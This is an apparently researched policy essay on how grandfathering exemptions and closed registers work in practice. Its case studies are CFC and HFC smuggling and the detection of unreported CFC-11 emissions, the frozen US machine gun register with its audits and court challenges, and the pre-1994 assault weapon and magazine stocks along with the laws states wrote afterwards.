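The often-repeated figure of 38,000 tonnes for illegal trade is the top of a range. Chatham House wrote in 2002 that government and industry estimates for 1995, probably the peak year, ranged from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes worldwide, and that the higher number equalled 15% of world consumption. Later accounts omit the lower number and cover a longer period. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the European industry body EFCTC, puts illegal trade at up to 38,000 tonnes "every year" in the mid-1990s, equal to 20%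 of legal trade. The Environmental Investigation Agency's 2012 slides, *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances*, give 40,000 tonnes a year for the late 1990s, when Chatham House thought smuggling had already declined.

*ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study for the treaty's parties, uses a lower figure of up to 20,000 tonnes a year for the mid-1990s. Smuggling probably exceeded 10,000 tonnes a year at its peak, while 38,000 tonnes is possible but seems poorly supported. Even 10,000 tonnes is much more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes that Dehon thought Europe genuinely recycled each year.

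### What governments did about it

The United States checked claims about recycled gas one shipment at a time. From 1995, a company that wanted to import used CFC had to petition the Environmental Protection Agency and identify where the gas had come from, so that officials could contact the source. This was a better test than chemical analysis, because the gas's history was harder to fake than its purity. It could still fail if smugglers had actually used new gas for a short time, as in South Africa. After campaigners passed on the Singapore dealer's account, the US authorities stopped licensing "recycled" CFC from Singapore.

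The Netherlands stopped trying to distinguish new CFCs from regenerated ones much sooner. Its inspectors had found several dozen tonnes of new CFC labelled as regenerated, and the government banned all imports of CFCs and halons from January 1995. A Dutch committee thought that only a total import ban would work. The US Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning about feathers in *Andrus v. Allard*.

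Congress taxed CFCs that dealers already held through a floor stocks tax. On 1 January each year, anyone holding more than a small quantity for sale or manufacturing owed the difference between the new rate and the tax already paid. A dealer who held 10,000 pounds when the rate rose from $4.35 to $5.35 a pound owed $10,000. Without the floor stocks tax, dealers could have stocked up just before each tax increase and sold afterwards at the higher price.

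This removed the tax advantage of buying early, though holders could still profit as supplies grew scarcer. It also made dealers count and declare their stocks each year, which gave officials a partial record of the legacy stock. It could not stop smuggling, because people who had evaded the original tax were unlikely to pay the additional one. But the tax did bring revenue investigators into the search for smugglers. A fraud scheme uncovered in 1996 had avoided $22 million in tax on CFC-12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). At the 1995 rate, that is the tax on nearly 1,900 tonnes.

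Europe had no such tax to deter early buying. Austria's CFC imports doubled from 744 tonnes in 1993 to 1,518 in 1994, the year before it joined the EU. *Down To Earth* reports a belief that companies were stockpiling CFCs before imports required a licence, to sell to other member states later.

The treaty itself had no licensing requirement until its parties amended it in 1997. UNEP's *Article 4B* required each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed substances, by 2000 or within three months of the amendment taking effect for it. Used gas still did not count towards consumption, but it now needed a permit. The same amendment, in the text UNEP publishes, required any country still unable to stop producing a substance after its deadline to ban exports of used and recycled quantities of that substance, except for destruction. Russia had been in that position.

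Licensing helped less than its wording suggested. By October 2001 only 63 countries had ratified the amendment. Clark and Newman found that Nepal had capped that year's imports of ozone-depleting substances at 26 tonnes, while traders there held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes. Brack and colleagues found in 2006 that hardly anyone had assessed whether the licensing systems worked, and that many countries did not license exports. Customs departments rarely compared their import records with the exporting country's records, although the two differed by as much as 2,000 tonnes of CFC a year for some pairs of Asia–Pacific countries. The treaty secretariat's 2025 review of 100 licensing systems found that only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports and only 29 issued one for each shipment.

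Smuggling into Europe and the United States fell in the late 1990s. Brack and colleagues attribute this to better enforcement, tighter rules and falling demand, though the effects of the three are hard to separate. An American task force that began in 1995 secured 119 convictions or guilty pleas between 1998 and mid-2003, with 76 years of prison sentences and 900 tonnes seized. The EU banned most sales and uses of CFCs, so smugglers could no longer pass their gas off as lawful recycled stock. Dealers adapted by labelling CFC-12 as HCFC-22, which was still legal.

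Closing factories may have done more than any of these measures. A World Bank initiative raised money to end Russian production by the end of 2000, and the treaty's fund paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years ahead of the deadline. Chatham House considered closing plants possibly the most cost-effective option. The approach worked because there were few producers, and it ended the supply of new gas to every country at once.

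### The gas still inside old equipment

CFC emissions continued after production ended because existing equipment and foam still contained the chemicals. Scientists call this legacy stock a "bank", and the treaty's accounts do not include it. Refrigerators and car air conditioners can lose their gas within years or decades, while the foam in a building's insulation may hold CFC-11 for much longer.

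Researchers estimate the bank from what factories made and what has since reached the air, because an inventory would require inspecting old buildings and appliances around the world. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a share of each year's production escapes at once, the rest joins the bank, and a share of the bank leaks out each year. The researchers assigned a range of plausible values to production and to both shares, then gave more weight to the combinations whose emissions matched atmospheric measurements.

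Researchers found larger banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 than recent international assessments had suggested, large enough to explain much of the emissions of both gases at the time. They estimate that the gas, if nobody recovers it, could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their estimate of the banks is higher partly because they allowed for factories having made more CFC than companies and governments reported. Errors in old production records can therefore distort estimates of the remaining banks decades later.

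### New CFC-11 hidden among old leaks

Uncertainty about the bank can hide new production. Suppose that a million tonnes of CFC-11 remain in old foam and 3% leaks out each year, so emissions are 30,000 tonnes. If emissions rise to 43,000 tonnes, no one can tell from the global total alone whether a secret factory is responsible or the leakage rate has risen to 4.3%, perhaps because builders are demolishing more old buildings.

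Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, and its concentration in the atmosphere was falling steadily. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) showed that this decline had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain part of the slowdown but probably not all of it. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia, and the paper gave unreported production as the most likely cause.

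*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the source of the emissions. The study used continuous measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island, where the CFC-11 concentration jumps when the wind brings polluted air. Weather models were used to trace each jump back to the regions the air had crossed. The study estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Much of the world had no stations close enough to show where the rest came from.

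They concluded that new production and use was the probable cause. The pattern of emissions supports this conclusion, since old foam leaks slowly wherever buildings contain it and would not normally cause a sudden rise concentrated in one region. The factories probably made considerably more CFC-11 than the monitors detected, because foam retains much of the gas used to make it. The retained gas is now part of the bank and can't be distinguished from gas made in the 1980s.

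Global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019, after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. But the bank estimates suggest that CFC-11 may not have been the only gas with unexplained emissions. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley and colleagues, 2021) put these emissions in 2014–2016 at about 23,000 tonnes a year for CFC-11 and 18,000 for CFC-12. Both figures depend on how long each gas survives in the atmosphere, which the study also had to estimate.

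Governments learned of the violation because CFC-11 eventually escapes into the air, which anyone can sample. Their licensing systems and production reports had not revealed it. Moving or reselling an accelerator leaves no comparable trace.

### Illegal trade since the CFC phase-out

Smuggling moved to developing countries as their own limits took effect. Brack and colleagues estimated in 2006 that it amounted to 10–20% of legal trade, or 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. They based the percentage on a few countries with active enforcement and on the boasts of Chinese dealers to undercover investigators. Such figures are loose. In one of the supporting cases, they treat about 900 tonnes smuggled into India as 20% of national consumption, while Clark and Newman had called nearly the same amount 12%.

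As restrictions expanded, smugglers turned to HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs, and then to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies stockpiled HFCs heavily in 2014, the year before EU limits took effect. By 2018 some prices had reached six to thirteen times their earlier level, and illegal imports surged. The European industry estimated in 2022 that illegal HFCs could make up as much as 30% of the market. This upper bound comes from companies that lose sales to smugglers, but a 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen found that about 25% of one common HFC there was illegal.

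Seizures of ozone-depleting substances and HFCs rose 115% between the ninth and tenth rounds of Operation Demeter, a worldwide customs exercise, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's 2025 briefing. The rise may reflect better searching as much as more smuggling. The agency thinks illegal trade in HFCs could exceed that in CFCs, because the market is larger, online sales are easy and there are many more blends to identify.

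Most of these HFC smugglers evade import quotas and do not need to claim that their gas is old. But they exploit a similar weakness, since border controls do not track gas once it is inside a country. In the Hessen survey, 68% of respondents did not know whether a quota covered the gas they had bought. Germany changed its law in 2021 to make everyone in the supply chain document the link between their HFCs and a quota.

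## The closed register of American machine guns since 1986

The US government has kept a register of machine guns since 1934. In 1986 Congress closed it to new guns for private owners, who may still keep and sell those already registered. Because each gun has a serial number, the register can list guns individually and name the holder of each. Officials had no such list for CFCs, which are hard to trace because one kilogram of refrigerant looks like any other.

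### From a tax to a freeze

American law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically with a single operation of the trigger. The definition also covers the receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, and parts that turn another gun into a machine gun. In *United States v. Berger*, a federal appeals court opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2026) writes that the first widely available model, the Thompson, became popular with bootleggers, while police found it too inaccurate for a crowded street. At least 29 states banned possession of machine guns between 1925 and 1934.

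In the National Firearms Act of 1934, Congress taxed machine guns instead of banning them. Anyone who made or transferred one owed $200, more than $4,000 in today's money. The act also required a register of all machine guns, silencers, and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns outside the federal government's control. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) now keeps that register.

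In 1968 Congress gave people with unregistered weapons 30 days, ending on 1 December, to register them without penalty. Any weapon still unregistered after the amnesty became contraband, according to *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2007). Its owner could no longer register it and had to give it up, which gave owners a strong reason to register before the deadline. From then on, only makers, manufacturers and importers could register new weapons.

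The freeze was an amendment to the Firearm Owners' Protection Act, which became law on 19 May 1986. The provision, now section 922(o) of title 18 of the US Code, bans possession of machine guns except those in government hands and those lawfully possessed before that date. According to a House report that year, racketeers and drug traffickers used machine guns for intimidation and murder. Since lawful possession already required registration, an owner could use a gun's registration to prove that it predated the cut-off.

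The House had adopted the amendment on 10 April, so makers had less than six weeks to register extra guns. Every entry includes a registration date, so ATF could in principle directly count the surge of guns stockpiled in those weeks.

### How a gun changes hands

Each entry in the register lists the gun's make, model and serial number, and the name and address of the person entitled to possess it. An owner must get ATF's approval before handing the gun to a buyer. The buyer submits fingerprints and a photograph, and examiners check that the transfer complies with state and federal rules. ATF then updates the register, and the new owner must keep the approved form as proof. Gifts and bequests also need approval. Possessing an unregistered gun, or one registered to someone else, carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

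A transfer does not change the number of guns. Privately owned guns leave the stock when people destroy, export or surrender them, and no new ones can replace them, so the number that private owners may trade should only fall.

### A count that has risen

The category of "transferable" machine guns, those that private individuals may buy and sell, should be closed, but ATF's published count has risen by a third. SayUncle's *NFRTR data* (2019), a post on a gun blog, reports that the agency gave a figure of 175,977 in answer to a freedom-of-information request. ATF's *Data & Statistics*, a web page updated in May 2026, puts the number at about 234,718 in June 2025.

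The gap of 59,000 is more likely to come from a difference in counting than from new guns. ATF designed the register to check whether a particular gun belongs to a particular person, and warns that the register cannot produce exact totals by type. The 2025 figure may include guns that no longer work and guns that police forces, dealers or people abroad now hold. The earlier answer separately listed 17,020 dealers' samples from before the cut-off, but adding them would close less than a third of the gap. Some of the rest may be guns that were missing from the database and were added after their owners produced approved forms.

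Manufacturers still have to register the machine guns they make for government buyers, so the register as a whole was never closed. The figures below for 2006 come from the Office of the Inspector General, those for 2019 from an ATF table in the GunPolicy.org literature library, and those for later years from ATF.

| Date | What the figure covers | Machine guns |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Whole register | 391,532 |
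| May 2019 | Guns listed by state | 699,977 |
| May 2024 | Guns listed by state | 782,958 |
| June 2025 | Whole register, including exported guns | 2,382,403 |
| June 2025 | Transferable guns only | 234,718 |

Only about a tenth of the entries in June 2025 were for transferable guns. The total far exceeds the count by state, mainly because it includes exported guns, whose records ATF keeps, and guns with no state listed.

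These numbers can't measure how quickly the old guns are disappearing. If 1% had disappeared each year since 1986, about a third would be gone by 2025, but the register would show this only if owners reported the losses and ATF removed the entries. Someone could also use the entry for a gun that no longer exists to pass off an unregistered gun as the registered one, and an inspector could notice this only by examining the gun.

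### Prices and repairs

The freeze made registered guns scarce, and common models that sold for hundreds of dollars before 1986 now sell for five figures. Buyers pay mostly for the right to own the gun, since a police department can buy a new one of the same type for far less.

At these prices, the incentive to repair a broken gun is much stronger than the incentive to repair a car in Gruenspecht's model. An owner who would scrap a $1,000 gun rather than spend $1,500 repairing it would pay for the same repair on a $20,000 gun. Owners can also replace a worn barrel or spring without affecting the registration, which is tied to the receiver. The rate of loss is therefore probably very low.

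The transfer tax now does little to restrain sales. According to a Justice Department notice, it is still $200 for machine guns, which is 1% of the price of a $20,000 gun.

### What audits found in the register

In 1996, ATF disclosed that the head of its National Firearms Act office had spoken at a training session about an alleged 50% error rate in the register. The Justice Department's *Discovery Issues* advised prosecutors to give this material to defendants in new cases until ATF had overhauled the register. Larson, a long-time critic of the register, writes that a congressional committee chairman asked for the first outside audit in 1997, and that the Treasury's inspector general published two reports in late 1998.

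The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the register again in 2007, after citizens complained that mistakes in it could lead to wrongful convictions. The inspector general's office surveyed ATF's inspectors, 299 of whom had checked dealers with weapons under the act. Of these, 46.5% said they found a mismatch between the register and a dealer's stock "always" or "most of the time". When there was a mismatch, 44.4% said the register was at fault "always" or "most of the time", while only 2% said that about the dealer. Dealers' paperwork resolved most mismatches, but about one in four required further research by ATF.

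These answers could arise even if far fewer than half the entries were wrong. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an inspector checking a dealer with 100 guns would find at least one error 63% of the time. The survey also covered dealers' stocks, which ATF inspects, so it provides little evidence about guns in private homes.

The review found that some of the causes were in the database, which could create two records for one gun, inflating a count, and in searches, which could miss older records with empty fields, lowering it. Missed records are a particular problem for transferable guns because they all date from before the freeze. In March 2007 ATF also had 61 unresolved reports of mismatches, and at some dealers the errors could remain for three years, until the next inspection.

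The Office of the Inspector General found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution, and the trade association for these weapons supplied no examples of wrongful seizures when asked. Prince Law Offices' *OIG Documents Reveal Issues with the ATF's National Firearms Registration* (2017) argues that the survey papers behind the review, released after a lawsuit, differ greatly from its findings. On this evidence, the register seems adequate for checking a gun whose owner has the approved form, but poor for measuring how many old guns remain.

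ATF's workload has grown from about 42,000 forms in 2005 to 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the recent growth seems to come from silencers, which private owners can still register. The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* reports that one man registered a potato as a silencer in January 2026, and suggests that ATF had put speed before thoroughness. Nobody can add a machine gun to the closed part of the register this way, but the case shows that an entry is weak evidence of what was registered unless someone inspects the object.

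### Registered guns and crime

The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights site, claims that fully automatic guns have "virtually never" featured in crimes, but offers no figures. The claim is plausible for registered guns, because their owners have passed official checks, ATF has their names, and they could lose a very valuable possession by misusing it. ATF seized 1,280 machine guns in 2006, but that total does not show whether the claim is true, because it combines unregistered guns from criminal investigations with registered and unregistered guns from inspections of dealers.

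Criminals also have easier sources. A conversion device makes an ordinary semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and the law treats the device itself as a machine gun. Such devices appear in many of the recent prosecutions:

- Police in Memphis found a handgun with a device attached in the car of a man who had shot at a police car, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Machine Gun Ban is Constitutional, Sixth Circuit Says* (2025).
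- A defendant in Mississippi allegedly had 20 devices for converting pistols, according to The Trace's *Musket vs. AR-15* (2025).
- A Texas case involved a shooting with a converted handgun, as AmmoLand's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Post-1986 Machine Gun Ban* reports.
- In the case that Bibas decided, federal agents found 13 automatic guns, mostly variants of the AK-47, in a Pennsylvania house, and evidence that the occupants had bought conversion parts.

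Prosecutors bring these charges only over guns outside the exemption, so the cases can't show how often criminals use registered ones. They do show that someone who wants an automatic weapon for a crime doesn't need to steal a registered gun or pass off a new one as old. The freeze capped the lawful stock, but illegal supply came from guns and parts the register never covered.

The freeze alone does not explain the apparently low level of crime with registered guns. By 1986 the government had taxed and registered machine guns for 52 years, many states had banned them, and the amnesty had given owners a chance to declare guns missing from the register. Congress was therefore closing an existing register. A government that started a register of accelerators on the cut-off date would be closer to the position of Congress in 1934, when registration began. Congress's 1994 ban on assault weapons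 had no register.

### Court challenges up to late 2026

One legal argument against the freeze is that Congress lacked the power to pass it. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states but gives it no general power to write criminal law, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools for this reason. A year later Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge, called the freeze, section 922(o), "the closest extant relative" of that law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Temple Gun Club v Bondi Complaint* (2026) quotes him in challenging the freeze on behalf of a Texas club with more than 1,000 members. It concedes that the club's argument conflicts with a 1997 precedent of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

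Other challengers rely on the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. A Kansas judge dismissed machine gun charges in August 2024 because prosecutors had not shown such a tradition, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Federal judge tosses Kansas machine gun possession case on Second Amendment grounds*. A Mississippi judge found the freeze unconstitutional in January 2025, and the Justice Department appealed.

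Appeals courts have sided with the government. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits did so in 2025, the Tenth in the Kansas case. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban in Split Decision* describes a similar result in a case about a transfer to an undercover agent. The Buckeye Firearms Association reports that the Eleventh Circuit affirmed a conviction over conversion devices in 2026. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held in the opinion by Bibas that machine guns are not in common use for lawful purposes and that governments may ban weapons associated mainly with crime.

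The size of the register has become evidence in this dispute. In April 2026, the full Fifth Circuit voted 10 to 7 against rehearing a challenge in *United States v. Wilson*. Judge Don Willett agreed with that outcome because he thought the case was poorly suited to the question, but he doubted that machine guns could be "unusual" when ATF had registered millions. He cited the total of 2,382,403, which includes government-owned, exported and broken guns. The count of 234,718 transferable guns is a better measure of lawful private ownership, but it is weak evidence of how many people would own machine guns if they could, because the freeze keeps private ownership rare.

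In January a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel rejected the appeal of the defendant, Jamaion Wilson, holding that a 2016 precedent bound it (Fifth Circuit, 2026). He took his case to the Supreme Court in July. In November the full Fifth Circuit also declined to take up the Temple Gun Club case, this time by a single vote (Edwards, 2026, *A Single Vote Keeps a Major Challenge to the Machine Gun Ban on Ice*). But in July it had agreed to reconsider whether Congress's commerce power allows it to ban felons from possessing guns. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Fifth Circuit to Go En Banc to Review Constitutionality of 922(g)(1)* (2026) says this case could have major consequences for federal gun law, and a ruling against the government would weaken the argument for the machine gun freeze.

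A separate ruling has weakened the register for other weapons. In 2025 Congress cut the tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns to zero. In August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that without the tax, Congress had no constitutional basis for requiring their registration (KUNC, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, 2026). The ruling applies only to the plaintiffs and does not cover machine guns, which are still subject to the $200 tax.

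If the Supreme Court struck down section 922(o) alone, the 1934 rules would still apply, and private buyers in states that allow machine guns could register new ones. The old guns would lose most of their scarcity value, so an owner who paid $20,000 for one has a financial reason to want the freeze to remain.

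## Weapons and magazines made before the 1994 US ban

In September 1994, eight years after closing the machine gun register, Congress banned new assault weapons and large ammunition magazines for private buyers. It exempted existing ones, this time without registering them. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation funded by the US Justice Department, found that criminals used fewer assault weapons after the ban. Their use of guns with large magazines did not fall, at least in the early years, probably because so many old magazines remained in circulation.

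### What the ban covered and what it spared

A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and loads the next by itself. The law banned some semiautomatics by name, including AR-15 and AK-type rifles and the TEC-9 pistol. It also banned any other semiautomatic with at least two military-style features from a list, which for rifles included a folding stock, a bayonet mount and a flash hider. ATF identified 118 models and variations that met the definition.

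These features had little to do with how a gun fired, so makers removed them and sold nearly the same gun. Intratec, the maker of the TEC-9, brought out the AB-10 ("after ban"), which lacked only the threaded barrel and barrel shroud. An early draft of the bill would also have covered "substantial substitutes", but legislators narrowed this to exact copies to win broader support. They also dropped a requirement to register later sales of the exempt guns.

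The ban on magazines holding more than ten rounds affected more of the market than the ban on weapons, because many guns that stayed legal could use those magazines. Its effect also depended more on what happened to the old stock. For example, the AB-10, which was sold legally after the ban, accepted the 32-round magazines made for the TEC-9. A buyer could lawfully put an old magazine in the new gun and get most of what Congress had tried to ban.

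The ban exempted any assault weapon that someone lawfully possessed on 13 September 1994, including dealers' inventory. For magazines, the date of manufacture mattered instead, and the law banned only those made after that day, according to ATF's *Implementation of Public Law 103-322* (1995). The ban therefore didn't cover a magazine that had been in a foreign warehouse since 1980, and a dealer could import it years later.

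Congress limited the whole ban to ten years. A government notice, *Portions of Regulations in Part 478 that are no longer effective*, records that the ban lapsed at 12:01 am on 13 September 2004.

### Proving that a magazine was new

Magazines generally had no serial numbers before the ban, so nobody could look up their age. Factories could still make new ones for the police and the government, and to distinguish these from older magazines, Congress required each to carry a serial number showing that it was made after the cut-off. ATF added a second mark, "RESTRICTED LAW ENFORCEMENT/GOVERNMENT USE ONLY". ATF also let a manufacturer put the same serial number on every magazine, so the number showed that a magazine was new without identifying it.

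Section 922(w), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* (1996), also placed the burden of proof on the government when a defendant claimed that a magazine was exempt. A magazine without a serial number was presumed legal to possess. The neighbouring provision on assault weapons had no such presumption.

Suppose police found an unmarked 30-round magazine in a car in 1998. The missing mark would show that the magazine was made before the ban only if every maker had obeyed the law and marked new magazines. Someone making magazines illegally had no reason to mark them, and leaving off the mark gave his customers a legal defence. To win the case, prosecutors would need other evidence of the magazine's age, such as a design that did not exist in 1994 or testimony from someone who saw it being made.

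The marks could therefore stop police magazines from reaching private owners, but they did little to stop people from passing off new magazines as old ones. Marking the old magazines instead would have made any unmarked magazine suspect, but owners would have had to bring in tens of millions of cheap items.

### The stock in 1994 and what was added to it

Koper and colleagues estimate that there were more than 1.5 million privately owned assault weapons when the ban took effect. This figure combines an estimate of about 1 million around 1990 with the roughly 500,000 that the leading American makers produced from 1989 through 1993. The 1990 estimate was probably based on a definition that did not exactly match the law's. The two figures may overlap slightly, and neither includes weapons made in 1994.

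The figure for magazines is even less certain. Industry sources thought at least 25 million large magazines were available in the United States in 1995. A national survey found that in 1994 Americans owned about 25 million guns fitted with magazines of ten rounds or more. The industry's figure seems low because many owners keep several magazines for one gun, although the survey also counted guns with ten-round magazines, which the ban did not cover.

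Makers and buyers had plenty of warning. Roth and Koper's earlier evaluation, which covered 1994 to 1996, found that prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by more than 50% while Congress debated the ban. Factories responded by making more than an extra year's normal supply of assault weapons and legal substitutes in 1994. An extra year's output of assault weapons, at the average rate of the previous five years, would be about 100,000 guns, or 7% of the estimated stock. Assault weapon prices fell almost to their old level in 1995 and 1996.

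People who bought when prices peaked, planning to resell later, therefore lost money. For its first two years, the ban did not make the weapons noticeably scarcer in shops. Koper and colleagues warned in 2004 that if Congress merely discussed extending the ban to new models, prices and production of those models would probably rise again.

Imports kept adding to the stock of magazines after the cut-off. Importers brought in 4.7 million pre-ban magazines from 1995 through 2000, with the largest number in 1999. The average was nearly 800,000 a year, or about 3% of the 1994 stock of 25 million. Unless owners lost, broke or discarded more than 3% of their magazines each year, the legal stock was larger in 2000 than in 1994. The imports were lawful if the magazines were made before the ban, but some may have been new ones passed off as old, because a foreign factory could make a magazine that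 looked the same by leaving off the markings.

In 1998, the Clinton administration banned imports of another 58 foreign rifles that could take large military magazines, but the ban did not restrict the magazines themselves.

### How criminal use changed

Koper and colleagues measured criminal use mainly from police records of recovered guns, comparing the share that were assault weapons before and after the ban. A share is a better measure than a count because gun crime of every kind fell in the 1990s, so the number of assault weapons used in crime could have fallen without any ban.

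Before 1994, the most common banned weapons made up between 1% and 6% of the guns in the local data. The share was 2% in Baltimore, 3% in Miami and 6% in Milwaukee, where the data covered only guns from murder investigations. After the ban, the share fell in all six cities studied (these three, Boston, St. Louis and Anchorage), by between 17% and 72% of its earlier level. National data on guns that police reported to ATF showed a consistent pattern.

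Most of the decline came from assault pistols, which criminals had used more often than assault rifles. The use of assault rifles in crime did not clearly decline. Crimes with them were rare, which makes any trend hard to see, and someone who wanted one could buy a legal near-copy.

Large magazines were involved in much more gun crime than assault weapons were. Before the ban, between 14% and 26% of guns used in crime had one. In Baltimore, Milwaukee, Louisville and Anchorage, criminal use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in the use of assault weapons. Koper and colleagues thought the likely cause was the "immense stock" of exempt magazines and the imports that added to it. The difference between the two trends is consistent with the size of the stocks, since there were at least 16 pre-ban large magazines for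 every pre-ban assault weapon. It is also consistent with the ban on assault weapons mostly moving people to similar guns.

### Why Koper thought it too early to judge

Koper and colleagues did not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, because the use of large magazines in crime had not yet fallen. They also thought it was too early to call the ban a failure. The exemption meant that any effect would be gradual, and they thought the full effect might still be several years away when the law was about to expire.

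Even the ban's full effect might have been too small to measure. In a study of handgun attacks in one city, attackers fired more than ten shots in 3% of the incidents with gunfire, and those incidents produced almost 5% of the gunshot victims. Removing every large magazine would have prevented only some of those injuries, since an attacker could still fire ten shots and reload. A change of one or two per cent in gunshot injuries would be hard to detect in a decade when gun crime fell to some of its lowest levels in many years and Congress also introduced background checks for gun buyers.

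Data from Virginia later gave some support to the idea of a delayed effect. The Washington Post analysed a state database of guns recovered by police, and Koper used the results in later work. The share of guns with large magazines was between 13% and 16% from 1994 to 2000, fell to 9% by 2004, and rose to 20% by 2010, after the ban had ended. We would expect this pattern if old magazines took most of a decade to become scarce. But the data cover only one state, with no comparison state that kept the ban, so other changes in the guns criminals used could explain part of the pattern.

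*Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines*, from the Vermont Legislative Research Service, cites a survey in which 37% of police agencies said they had noticed criminals using assault weapons more after the ban expired. The survey is weaker evidence because it records officers' impressions.

### Mass shootings and the dispute over method

Since the ban ended, researchers have focused on mass shootings, where an effect should be easier to find. Koper and colleagues describe 15 mass shootings between 1984 and 1993. Six involved assault weapons or other semiautomatics with large magazines, a much higher share than in ordinary gun crime.

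Louis Klarevas and two colleagues published the best-known study of magazine bans in 2019. They counted 69 shootings between 1990 and 2017 in which at least six victims died. On average, attacks with large magazines killed 62% more people than the others. States without a ban on large magazines had shootings this deadly at more than twice the rate of states with a ban, and had more than three times as many deaths from them a year.

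The difference in deaths alone does not show that the magazines caused it, because someone who plans to kill as many people as possible may choose both a large magazine and a crowded place. The comparison between states is more relevant to policy, but states with magazine bans also tend to have other strict gun laws and differ from the rest in many other ways. With only 69 events over 28 years, a few shootings or a threshold other than six deaths can change the result. Available reports of a shooting may also omit the magazine's capacity.

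Exemptions for old magazines complicate almost any study of these laws. Researchers normally count a state as having a ban from the day the law takes effect. If residents keep their old magazines, the first years under the ban will resemble the years before it, so an average over the whole period will understate the ban's eventual effect.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND rated the evidence that bans on large magazines reduce mass shootings as limited, and the evidence on whether assault weapon bans do so as inconclusive. "Limited" is the weakest RAND rating that still points in one direction. It seems about right for magazines, since the mechanism is plausible and the findings mostly agree, but none of the studies can fully separate the effects of the bans from other differences between states that passed them and states that did not.

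### How states changed the design

Eleven states and the District of Columbia had their own assault weapon bans by late 2025, and most treat weapons that predate their bans more strictly than the 1994 federal ban did. The table is based on the Vermont Legislative Research Service's comparison.

| Treatment of assault weapons owned before the ban | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Owner may keep and transfer them without registration | Washington |
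| No registration, but transfers only within the family | Delaware |
| No registration and no transfers | Maryland, Rhode Island |
| Registration and a licence, transfers allowed | Massachusetts, New Jersey |
| Registration and no transfers | California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, New York |
| No exemption | District of Columbia |

A ban on transfers eventually ends the exemption, because the weapons cannot pass to new owners inside the state and the lawful stock shrinks as owners die or move away. The ban also removes most of the incentive to pass off a new weapon as old, because dealers cannot lawfully sell old weapons there either. California, Connecticut and Illinois further limit where owners may keep or use their old weapons.

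Registration depends on owners coming forward, and many did not. Connecticut and New York both tightened their laws in 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting. Connecticut owners registered about 50,000 assault weapons by the deadline at the start of 2014 and filed about 38,000 declarations of large magazines. The Hartford Courant reported that year that estimates of unregistered assault weapons in the state ranged from 50,000 to 350,000. Those estimates imply that between one-eighth and one-half of the state's assault weapons were registered.

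New York released its registration figures in 2015, after a court ordered it to. About 24,000 people had registered about 44,000 weapons. If the gun industry's estimate of 1 million assault weapons in the state was right, owners registered fewer than one in twenty. But the industry opposed the law and had no actual count, so the true rate could be several times higher.

States have been stricter with magazines. New York had copied the federal exemption for magazines made before September 1994 but abolished it in 2013. New Jersey's 2018 law lowered the limit from 15 rounds to 10 and also covered magazines people already owned, according to Shore News Network's *D.C. Court Strikes Down Magazine Capacity Cap in Ruling* (2026). A 2022 Rhode Island law required residents to surrender or alter theirs or face up to five years in prison, according to Mint's *US Supreme Court declines to hear cases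 on assault rifle, high-capacity magazine*. Colorado, by contrast, still lets owners keep the large magazines they had before its ban.

### California's possession ban and the sales week of 2019

From 2000, California prohibited the sale of magazines holding more than ten rounds but let residents keep the ones they had. Supporters of a stricter law later argued that this law was almost impossible to enforce, because officers could not tell when someone had acquired a magazine. In 2016 the legislature and the voters both approved a ban on possessing these magazines, including those people already owned. Federal judge Roger Benitez blocked the ban two days before it was due to take effect in July 2017.

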